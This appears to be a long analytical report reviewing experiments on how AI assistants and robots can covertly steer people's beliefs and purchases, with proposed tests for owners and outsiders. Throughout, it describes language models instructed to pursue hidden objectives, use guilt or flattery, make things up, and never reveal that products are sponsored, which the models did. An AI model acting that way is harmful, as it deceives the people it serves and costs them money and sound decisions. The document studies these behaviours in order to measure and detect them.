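In the policy conversations only, the researchers looked for eight manipulative cues in the model's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group of people, casting doubt on people's sources of information, casting doubt on their perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a covert goal.

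Propensity was therefore more than three times as high with the instructions, but efficacy was almost the same, and no policy outcome differed significantly between the two versions.

One likely reason is that most of the persuasion came from ordinary one-sided argument, which both versions used. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) similarly found that the amount of factual content in a model's replies was among the main things that made them persuasive. If a model has already given someone five facts against a policy and none in favour, an appeal to guilt may add little.

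Beliefs changed less after conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more after those in which it maligned others or cast doubt on sources. No cue was associated with what people did afterwards. This doesn't prove that fear and guilt backfire, because the researchers didn't assign individual cues at random. A model may, for example, appeal to guilt when the person is already resisting.

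The count of cues is imprecise. Another language model did the counting, and it matched expert labels on 95 per cent of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of harder cases. Such errors weaken any measured relationship between cues and outcomes.

The instructions to manipulate may still do harm. In health, 55 per cent of people switched sides after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 41 per cent for the version told not to deceive. In finance, the model told to manipulate strengthened more beliefs. The researchers didn't count manipulative cues in health or finance, so the differences could come from the manipulative tactics or from the other version's orders not to deceive.

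Simulated users are a poor substitute for people in either measurement. When language models played the participants, the rates of manipulative cues were 64.5 and 22.3 per cent, more than double those in conversations with people. A provider can use simulations to find bad behaviour cheaply, but shouldn't report the simulated rate as the one its customers experience.

### An adviser with a hidden objective

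Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 233 people for *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each person, including those in the control group, discussed three imaginary situations with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In the financial situations, people chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop for someone with a stated budget and needs. In the emotional ones, they chose how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend or criticism at work.

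Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product available only by pre-order, an elaborate one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price and a subscription. The neutral adviser tried to help. The manipulative adviser was told to push one of the harmful options, and a third adviser had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics.

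| What people did after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, moved towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, moved towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives different figures for harmful financial shifts, 35.8 per cent with the neutral adviser and 62.3 per cent with the manipulative one. With those figures, the gap would be about 27 points instead of 33, which is still large. The count of harmful shifts also includes people who moved from one harmful option to another.

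The list of tactics made hardly any difference to people's choices, which fits the DeepMind result. This suggests that manipulation doesn't take special skill, and that a provider would only have to tell its assistant which product to favour.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were more susceptible in financial decisions than in emotional ones, perhaps because they trust a machine more on quantitative questions. The table supports this only weakly, because harmful shifts were more common in finance even with the neutral adviser. The hidden objective added nearly the same amount in both settings, 33 points in finance and 30 in the emotional situations.

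In finance, 87 per cent of those who talked to the manipulative adviser called it helpful, as did 79 per cent of those who talked to the version with tactics. In their general comments, 13 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked about one. The version with tactics mostly used pleasant ones, which an owner listening for threats and nagging would miss. It emphasised how happy the choice would make the person in 30 per cent of its financial replies and 46 per cent of its emotional ones, and used guilt in only 2 and 5 per cent.

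The participants had no personal stake in their choices, since the budgets and problems belonged to an imaginary person. The researchers also offered extra pay to the 10% of participants whose conversations were the best and most punctual, which may have encouraged people to cooperate with the adviser.

### An adviser that is always wrong

Owners deal with the same assistant every day, so they might learn to ignore one that gives bad advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. In the first three, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and could change their answers. The adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, and was allowed to make things up. Over the first four conversations,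 it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much that record affected the adviser's influence.

The third experiment was the strictest. For each student's fifth question, the researchers picked the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent. The adviser then argued for the wrong answer, regardless of its record on the earlier questions.

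| Share of students who accepted the wrong answer | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The students learned to discount the bad adviser when they got feedback, but without it, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still talked nearly half of them out of something they were almost certain of. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be chance, since those two groups had only about 90 students, so it doesn't show that people prefer liars.

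Confirmed good advice made students more likely to accept a wrong answer (top row). With confirmation, 67 per cent accepted it, compared with 38 per cent when the adviser had the same record but nobody had confirmed it. An assistant that is right about the weather and the bus times every morning may earn trust that its provider could exploit on a matter the owner can't check. But the experiment used similar questions throughout, so it did not test whether trust carries over from one subject to another.

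Conversation itself also mattered. Some students in the third experiment saw only a message stating which answer was correct, with no argument. Across all the groups, that message persuaded 17 per cent of them, while conversations persuaded 42 per cent.

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. When there was no feedback, the adviser persuaded students about 90 per cent of the time, whatever its record. Part of that was guesswork, because Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of these students would have switched by chance. Students did better when they knew something about the subject. In the first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, the adviser persuaded them 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong.

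Even with feedback, students couldn't tell why an adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had told the adviser to mislead them. An owner who catches his assistant in a false statement about prices will probably have the same difficulty, and may excuse it as a glitch even if the provider arranged it.

Owners get little feedback on the advice they receive at home. An owner soon finds out whether the shop was open, but he may never learn whether another insurance policy would have paid out more. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in these experiments, and it works without any facts he could check.

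### Whether AI persuades better than people

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people relied on AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and on human advisers 65 per cent. A good record also helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. But the human advisers were other participants with no particular skill in persuasion.

Other researchers have compared AI with skilled or financially motivated human persuaders. Akbulut and colleagues cite *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2026), in which language models could outdo people who had a financial incentive to persuade. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.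 Jones and colleagues, summarising the research on political opinions, make the weaker claim that models are as effective as expert debaters and political consultants.

It seems reasonable to assume that a current model can argue at least as well as a good salesman. That is little evidence of manipulation, since the model may win by using more relevant facts, which would be rational persuasion if the facts are true and fairly chosen. The ratio for donations also doesn't show how many people gave.

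An assistant's access to its owner may matter more than its skill at persuasion. The owner can turn away a canvasser, but the assistant is already in the home and will still be there the next day.

### Whether it helps to know the owner

An assistant could use what it remembers about its owner to tailor each argument to them. Researchers disagree about how much this adds. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than untailored ones. Other experiments found that political messages based on people's demographic and political profiles were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found only small gains from personalisation.

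Two studies cited in this dispute don't isolate the effect of having personal information about someone. In one, a set of short online debates, an AI given its opponents' age, sex and similar details changed their minds more often than human debaters did, but the difference could come from the details or from the debater being an AI. In the other, by Sabour and colleagues, all three advisers, including the neutral one, had a profile of the participant's personality, so there was no adviser without a profile for comparison.

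In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) separated two kinds of personalisation. They asked 240 people to rank three real but anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The companies were about equally attractive, so no ranking was plainly correct. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned by rotation, and presented it as its own judgement.

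For half the participants, the AI adapted its manner to their personality, for example by being talkative with extraverts. This had no reliable effect on the rankings. For an independently chosen half, the AI tied each argument to facts about their life and values, such as their job, income or household. This raised the share of participants who changed their ranking to 59.2 per cent, from 35.0 per cent. It also roughly doubled the odds of greater movement towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38).

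People noticed the tailoring and said it had influenced them, but their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence and likeability weren't detectably higher than other people's. A provider that tracked only customer ratings would therefore have missed the effect. In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment experience seemed more susceptible.

The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments were the same with or without the personal details. The ranking came from a rotation, so the AI would have used the same person's job and income to argue for any of the six possible rankings. This is close to what Klenk calls indifference to reasons, because the personal details made the advice sound suitable whether or not it was.

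The conflicting results on personalisation may be compatible. A voter's age and postcode are little help in arguing about a tax, but someone's income and plans do affect how much risk they should take. If this is right, personalisation will matter most in choices that depend on the owner's circumstances and that no single fact can decide, which include much of what people ask a household assistant. But the evidence for this comes largely from one experiment with 60 people in each of its four groups, and the large studies of political persuasion suggest otherwise. A tester should therefore compare how the assistant affects owners with and without access to their profiles.

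### From paid strangers to owners

None of these experiments tested owners with an assistant they had lived with. Some features of the experiments probably make the effect look larger than it would be at home, and others make it look smaller.

| Feature of the experiments | Likely effect on an estimate for owners |
|---|---|
| Researchers told the models to persuade, and in some cases let them lie | Too high, unless the provider gives similar instructions or training has the same result |
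| People judged invented products, stocks without names or puzzles | Too high for things the owner knows well |
| Money was imaginary or came from a small bonus | Too high for large purchases |
| People had little or no chance to check claims elsewhere | Too high, unless the owner never checks either |
| Researchers measured beliefs straight afterwards | Too high if the effect fades |
| The DeepMind control cards were also one-sided | Too low for the total effect of one-sided advice |
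| The adviser was a stranger and the exchange was short | Too low if trust grows with use |
| Some studies excluded people who were ill or warned people to think critically | Too low for vulnerable or unsuspecting owners |
| Participants were paid | Unclear, since they may try to please the researchers or may hardly pay attention |

Using a static control can push the estimate up or down. A conversation holds people's attention longer than a card and can explain what they didn't understand, so part of the chat's advantage in the DeepMind finance experiment may be ordinary teaching. The comparison would then overstate manipulation, although it still measures steering.

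These results are hard to apply to assistants on sale, mainly because the AI in the experiments was instructed to persuade. The experiments show what an assistant could do if its provider gave it a covert goal, but they don't show that assistants on sale have one. The results may also understate an assistant's influence, probably most of all because the conversations were short. Students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues spent just over a minute on each question. Some effects do last. Conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the reduction was still present two months later, but this doesn't show what months of daily contact would do.

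The DeepMind study's money results are the most cautious starting point for estimating how much an assistant with a covert goal might influence its owner. Conversation led between zero and ten more people per hundred to commit money than one-sided cards did. The much larger shifts in belief, and the 33-point result in the study by Sabour and colleagues, apply better to an owner who is choosing something unfamiliar and has no source of information except the assistant.

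### Running the test at home

A provider could adapt the protocol to real owners who agree in advance that their assistant may sometimes argue for an assigned product. It would first record each owner's preference, then randomly assign them to a neutral conversation, a conversation with a covert goal, or a plain list of facts and prices. The assigned product should rotate, as the stock rankings did, so that its quality can't explain the result. The provider would count what owners bought with their own money and ask about their preferences again a week later. Finally, it would reveal the covert goal, offer refunds and ask whether they still wanted the product. To detect a rise in purchases from 52 to 60 per cent, like the one in the finance experiment, it would need about 600 owners in each group.

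A single owner can't measure an average effect, but he can use parts of the method. Before asking for advice, he can write down what he would choose and how sure he is. After hearing the assistant's case, he can start a new conversation, say that he prefers the other option, and ask for an opinion. If the assistant argues just as enthusiastically for that option, its enthusiasm isn't evidence of which is better. He can also get some of the missing feedback by checking one factual claim a week, preferably about a price or a product, against a source the provider doesn't control.

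## Testing whether the assistant steers purchases

If a seller is paying a provider, the provider has a reason to make its assistant argue for the seller's product. By late 2026, several of the largest providers were selling advertising in or beside their assistants' answers. The largest experiment on sponsored recommendations described here suggests that owners should worry more about whether the assistant argues for a sponsored product than about where the product appears.

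### Who pays the provider

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October it was expanding them to 89 countries in total, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). The ads appear only on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company labels each ad as sponsored and shows it apart from the answer. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads, so someone asking about recipes may see an ad for grocery delivery. OpenAI reported in March that its measures of consumer trust had not changed. This is weak evidence that the promise is being kept, because users would not lose trust over steering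 they hadn't noticed.

Amazon allows advertising inside its assistant's suggestions, whereas OpenAI says it keeps advertising out of the answer. In May 2026, Amazon merged its shopping chatbot Rufus with Alexa+ to create Alexa for Shopping, which can compare products, fill a basket and buy an item when it reaches a target price. Customers can now text it for suggestions, and a sponsored product can be one of the few options it sends back. Purchases that it completes by itself stay free of ads, according to Digiday's *Amazon’s shopping agent now takes orders by text*.

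Even without the ads, Amazon has a motive to steer purchases because it runs the shop. It told the trade publication Modern Retail that customers make three times as many purchases on Alexa+ devices as they did with the original Alexa (*Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*). The figure doesn't show that Alexa+ caused the extra purchases, because keen shoppers may have been the first to try it.

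Google puts ads in the AI summaries above its search results and has been testing them in AI Mode, its conversational search. In December 2025 it said that the Gemini app had no ads and that there were no plans to add any. A few months later its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said the company was open to the idea (Shrivastava, 2026, *Google is now open to exploring inclusion of ads in Gemini app*), but was "not rushing anything" (Android Central, 2026, *Google flips the script, reportedly considers putting ads in Gemini app*).

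*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Copilot uses people's chat history to choose ads for them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) lists Meta among the companies experimenting with sponsored content in AI services.

An owner may find commission harder to spot than advertising. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that letting companies pay for a higher rank would be "catastrophic". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reports that he was more relaxed about transaction fees that leave the recommendations unchanged. If every shop pays the same fee, the provider has no reason to favour one of them, but if only some shops pay, it has a reason to favour those.

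The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders note in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that many ChatGPT users already believe they see paid placements in its answers. Users' suspicion isn't good evidence for or against paid placements, because people are poor at spotting this kind of promotion.

### Advertisements woven into answers

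Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked product recommendations into its replies. They told 179 Americans that the study was assessing the chatbot's personality. Each person was to use the chatbot for roughly 11 minutes, first for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and then for anything they liked. Some people got no ads, some got unlabelled ads, and the rest got ads with a small "Sponsored" link below the reply. The software guessed each person's interests and personality from what they typed, then chose a product to suit the topic. On average, products came up nearly eight times in a conversation.

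Between 67 and 88 per cent of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One person thought the mention of Marvel in their story was simply relevant. About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot to stop the ads than clicked the link.

People rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. But when a language model judged a smaller version of the chatbot on a standard set of conversations, it scored the replies lower in every category when the chatbot included ads. Once people learned about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. Good user ratings therefore don't rule out worse answers or a practice that those users would object to if they knew about it.

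Even with the results for its two language models combined, only about 60 people received each type of reply, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question. The chatbot also advertised in every reply where the product was remotely relevant. Real providers may advertise less often, which would probably make the ads less annoying but harder to notice.

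Tang and colleagues measured what people noticed and thought, but not what they bought. Tobias Werner and colleagues addressed buying in their 2024 paper, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, whose title states the finding. The paper is now mostly of historical interest. Salvi and colleagues describe the early experiments on steering consumers as limited to choices between two options or to constrained laboratory settings, and set out to test something closer to a real shop.

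### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly gave sponsored status to a random fifth of the books each person saw. They ran two experiments, in January and February 2026, and published their predictions and analysis plans beforehand.

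One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. People in the other four groups each talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which showed five books at a time. In the "chat placement" group, the sponsored book came first but was described as neutrally as the rest. In the "persuasion" group, the researchers told the model to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never reveal it was doing so. A fourth group got the same persuasion, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In the fifth group, the researchers told the model to persuade subtly enough to avoid suspicion.

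| Group | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book, before and after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% (18.3–26.5) | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1%, then 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% (22.5–31.2) | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3%, then 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% (56.4–65.9) | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6%, then 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% (50.6–60.4) | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8%, then 33.8% |
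| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% (35.9–45.5) | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2%, then 33.0% |

The sponsored books were a random fifth of those on offer, so if the promotion had no effect, people would have chosen one about 20 per cent of the time, however carefully they chose. With search placement, the rate was barely higher. With chat placement, it was about 7 points higher, and persuasion added another 34. All five models had similar effects.

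The models praised the sponsored books lavishly and often tied them to what the person had said about their tastes. They also played down the alternatives, often giving them only a flat sentence or a caveat. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models rarely made outright false claims in favour of sponsored books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model hedged more about the other books or described them more flatly. The study didn't control when the models used these tactics, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices, but it suggests that an owner should pay attention to what the assistant says about the products it doesn't recommend.

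When the model had to conceal its persuasion, it treated the books more equally, and fewer people chose the sponsored ones. The share who did was still almost double the share with search placement.

### What people noticed

After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who had then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the percentage of those books that were sponsored, averaged over the whole group, with zero for anyone who reported no bias.

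Only 22.3 per cent of the persuasion group reported bias, and not all of them had detected the persuasion. In the search group, 11.7 per cent also reported bias, but only about a quarter of the books they picked out were sponsored, close to what guessing would give. Persuasion therefore raised the share reporting bias by only about 11 percentage points. When the persuasion was concealed, the researchers could not distinguish the share reporting bias from that in the placement groups.

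When people in the persuasion group reported bias, 80 per cent of the books they picked out as favoured were ones the assistant had been promoting. An owner who suspects the assistant of pushing a particular product may well be right, but a lack of suspicion is weak evidence that the assistant is neutral.

### What the label did

In the group shown labels and a warning, 55.5 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent in the group without them. The 95 per cent interval for this 5.7-point difference, widened to allow for the researchers' ten comparisons, runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the difference could be chance. Labels may have helped somewhat, but more than half the people shown them still chose a sponsored book. The comparison is also weaker because the unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February,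 so the researchers didn't randomly divide one pool of people between them.

A label only tells the owner that someone paid. The model still wrote glowing descriptions of the sponsored books and lukewarm ones of the rest, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Only 39.9 per cent of the labelled group reported any bias. Some of the others may have thought that a disclosed advertisement didn't count as bias, or, as Salvi and colleagues suggest, may have seen the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice.

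The result doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT's ads if OpenAI keeps its promise. A labelled ad below an independent answer is closer to what the placement groups saw, where promotion had a much smaller effect. The experiment matters more for an assistant that includes a sponsored product among its own suggestions and explains why the owner might like it.

### How many people a purchase test needs

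The usual standard is to recruit enough people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power), while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate, with a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. The shares are 0.224 for search placement and 0.612 for persuasion. The bracketed part of the formula comes to 0.411 and the squared difference to 0.151, so *n* is about 22.

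| Difference to detect | Percentage points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement against persuasion (22.4% and 61.2%) | 38.8 | 22 |
| Search placement against concealed persuasion (22.4% and 40.7%) | 18.3 | 98 |
| Persuasion with and without labels (55.5% and 61.2%) | 5.7 | 1,170 |
| Search against chat placement (22.4% and 26.8%) | 4.4 | 1,500 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people. Correcting for multiple comparisons, as Salvi and colleagues did, requires even more.

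The experiment had about 400 people in each group and was designed to detect differences of about 10 points. That sample was far larger than needed to show that persuasion worked, but too small to settle whether placing sponsored products in a chat steers people more than placing them in search results. The estimated difference between the two placements was 4.4 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 12.7. A provider therefore can't cite this result as proof that moving sponsored products into a conversation is harmless.

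### Whether people minded being steered

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. The share who kept the book did not differ significantly between groups. Salvi and colleagues argue that if the models had merely pressured people into choosing books they didn't want, more people in the persuasion groups would have taken the dollar. They conclude that the models created real conviction. A defender of sponsored recommendations could go further and say that the customers were content, so nobody lost anything.

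That goes too far, because the dollar was the wrong alternative. Someone who prefers book A to book B may still prefer either to a dollar, and so would keep B after the model steered them to it. To find out whether the steering left people worse off, the researchers would have had to offer a swap for any of the other books, with neutral descriptions of each. The sponsored books were also chosen at random from the relevant results, so on average they were no worse than the others. A real company may pay to promote a product because it is more expensive or less suitable and wouldn't otherwise sell.

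The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with chat placement, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with search placement. In the persuasion group without labels, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book now gave it up, about one in six. Some may have been annoyed at the deception rather than disappointed with the book. But the drop may have been larger among people who chose a sponsored book, because the average includes people who chose an unsponsored one and had less reason to change their minds.

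The stakes were also low. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of people preferred a dollar to the book. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when offered two dollars. People who valued the book so little had no strong reason to resist a sales pitch, and they might be more careful with a washing machine or a pension. The results are a better guide to the small purchases a household assistant makes every week, such as coffee and dishwasher tablets, though Salvi and colleagues caution that they tested only books.

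Like the models in the earlier conversation experiments, these were instructed to persuade, so the results can't show whether any provider gives such instructions. In the two groups where the model had to hide its aim, the instructions also said that participants had agreed to be deceived, which may have made the models more likely to comply. A commercial provider couldn't honestly say that about its customers. But the labelled version worked without that statement, and models from five companies all followed their instructions. The obstacle to this kind of steering is the provider's restraint, which outsiders can't easily verify.

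### A test an outsider can run

An outsider can test for steering without reading the provider's instructions, by sending the same requests when the provider has a commercial interest in the answer and when it doesn't, then comparing the answers. ChatGPT is a convenient place to start because OpenAI lets people on the Free plan opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, so the tester can compare answers with and without ads on the same plan.

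1. Open several new accounts on the Free plan, in a country where ads run, and turn memory off. Toss a coin for each to decide whether it keeps the ads or opts out.
2. Write at least 50 ordinary requests, such as "Which ground coffee should I buy for a filter machine for under $10?" Send each one from both kinds of account at about the same time, in a new conversation.
3. Save the answers without the ads, and note separately which brands advertised.
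4. Ask someone who doesn't know which account produced each answer to record the brand it names first, the price, the number of words about each brand and any warnings about the others.
5. Compare how often the advertised brands come first with and without ads. Then make the same comparison between two groups of ad-free accounts, to see how much the answers vary by chance.

If an advertised brand came first in 20 per cent of answers without ads and 50 per cent with them, about 36 answers with ads and 36 without would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would take about 290 of each. Sending one request 290 times would show only how the assistant answers that request.

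A clear difference would be strong evidence against the promise that ads don't influence answers. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the provider might favour its advertisers even in answers to people who see no ads.

A willing seller, such as a small coffee roaster, could help test for that by advertising through OpenAI's self-service system in four weeks chosen at random out of eight. Every week, testers who had opted out of ads would ask for coffee recommendations and count how often the roaster's name appeared. If payment had no effect, the four advertising weeks would have the four highest counts only about once in 70 times, because there are 70 ways to choose four weeks from eight.

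Amazon's shop is harder to test this way because a customer can't remove the company's interest in making sales. The tester can still give the same specification to Alexa for Shopping and to an assistant that earns nothing from sales, then compare the total prices. The assistants will also differ for reasons unrelated to money, so a higher price from Alexa would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove steering.

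An owner can easily ask the assistant whether anyone paid for a recommendation. Only an admission is informative, because the assistant may have instructions never to reveal this, as the model did in two of the groups in the book experiment.

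## Testing what a robot's physical presence adds

A robot can say the same things as a smart speaker while also looking at its owner, pointing at an empty coffee tin and making a sad face. To test whether the body adds anything, a researcher has to give some people a request from the robot and others the same words, in the same voice, from a speaker or a screen. Most of the best-known experiments with robots lack that comparison, so they show how readily people go along with a robot, but those people might have gone along with a speaker too.

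### A friend's robot with odd requests

For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues invited 40 people, one at a time, to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each was supposedly there to make lunch with a friend, but the friend was out, so the visitor dealt with the friend's robot. The robot worked properly for some visitors. For the others, it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

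The robot then asked the visitor to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it asked the visitor to log in to the friend's account with a password it supplied.

Visitors rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but they complied with its requests about as often as those of the working robot. The University of Hertfordshire's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* says that 89.4 per cent of participants followed the robot's instructions. No whole number of the 40 participants gives that percentage, but 143 out of 160 requests does, so the university was probably counting requests.

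Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, report that 27 of the 40 visitors poured the juice. If both figures are right, visitors refused the other three requests only four times in 120 attempts, a compliance rate of about 97 per cent. Salem and colleagues found that willingness depended on the kind of request, including whether its effects were reversible. Orange juice poured into soil can't be recovered, unlike letters thrown in a bin.

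The experiment found that faults made no difference, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. With about 20 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 40 percentage points or more on any one request. A faulty robot might have lost a quarter of its influence on the juice request without the experiment detecting it.

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem and colleagues sorted the visitors' explanations of what they had done. Twenty-six of the 40 described following instructions without thinking, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". Eight mentioned the experiment or said they wouldn't normally behave like that, and six expressed regret. The researchers didn't ask directly whether being in an experiment had affected people, so the count of eight may miss others who were affected.

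Some visitors also saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and a few brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority. This seems to conflict with Washburn and colleagues' statement that nobody cited the robot's authority as a reason. Perhaps people were obeying the university, with the robot relaying its instructions.

The visitors didn't own the letters or the plant either. A guest can reasonably assume the friend told the robot to clear the table, but an owner knows whether he wants his letters. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how a robot might influence a carer, babysitter or new partner in the house than to how it might influence its owner.

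### Following a robot through smoke

The evacuation experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues is even better known. Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* describes how 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. Some volunteers first watched it enter the wrong room and go round in circles. Others saw it stop, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

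In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), researchers filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm while volunteers completed a questionnaire. In the main part of the experiment, all 26 volunteers followed a robot towards an exit they didn't know, including those who had just seen it take a roundabout route. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the refusal rate still extends to about 13 per cent.

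Several people said they had followed the robot because of its sign, which lit up during the evacuation. A lit sign on the wall might have had the same effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations from the researchers, including politeness, the participants' youth, a suspicion that the fire wasn't real, and a belief that following the robot was part of the task.

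Having the robot make mistakes during the emergency itself was the only way the researchers found to discourage people from following it. Even then, some followed it the wrong way, in some cases towards a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. An owner who saw a household robot get lost last week may still follow it today, so a test of whether he trusts a faulty robot less should include faults relevant to the decision he is making at the time.

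In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a robot outside a locked student dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people on their own did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. According to Washburn and colleagues, people on their own were as likely as groups to let the robot in when it carried a box of cookies, and many of those who let it in said afterwards that they had recognised a security risk. The robot's body stayed the same throughout, but compliance varied a great deal with whether it had a plausible errand and whether people were in a group. A provider could give a robot such an errand without changing its hardware.

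### The same request with and without a body

Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a robot's physical presence in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011). A robot, either in the room or on a live video link, directed people to move books. People cooperated on ordinary tasks in both cases, but they were more likely to carry out an odd request, to put books in the bin, when the robot was in the room. The robot communicated largely by gesture, so some people watching by video may have been less certain what it wanted.

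Jamy Li's *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared robots with their equivalents on screens. Robots in the room tended to be more persuasive, and people thought better of them. But people responded similarly to a real robot and an animated character when both appeared on a screen. Li concluded that being in the room matters more than having a physical body.

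The review supports the claim that a robot on the kitchen table will probably influence its owner more than a cartoon robot on his phone. It gives much less reason to think that the robot will influence him more than a smart speaker on the same table, because the speaker is physically present too. Li assessed the direction of the results but did not average their sizes, so the review has no figure to compare with the 27 percentage points for defaults.

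*Please Continue, We Need More Data* tested whether people would keep doing a tedious task because a robot told them to. About half continued even after saying they wanted to stop. Unlike some other comparisons, the study found no effect of embodiment when it used robots with different bodies. A robot's body may still matter, but this result is a reason not to attribute obedience to the body when the instruction alone may explain it.

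### Robots that plead and robots that tempt

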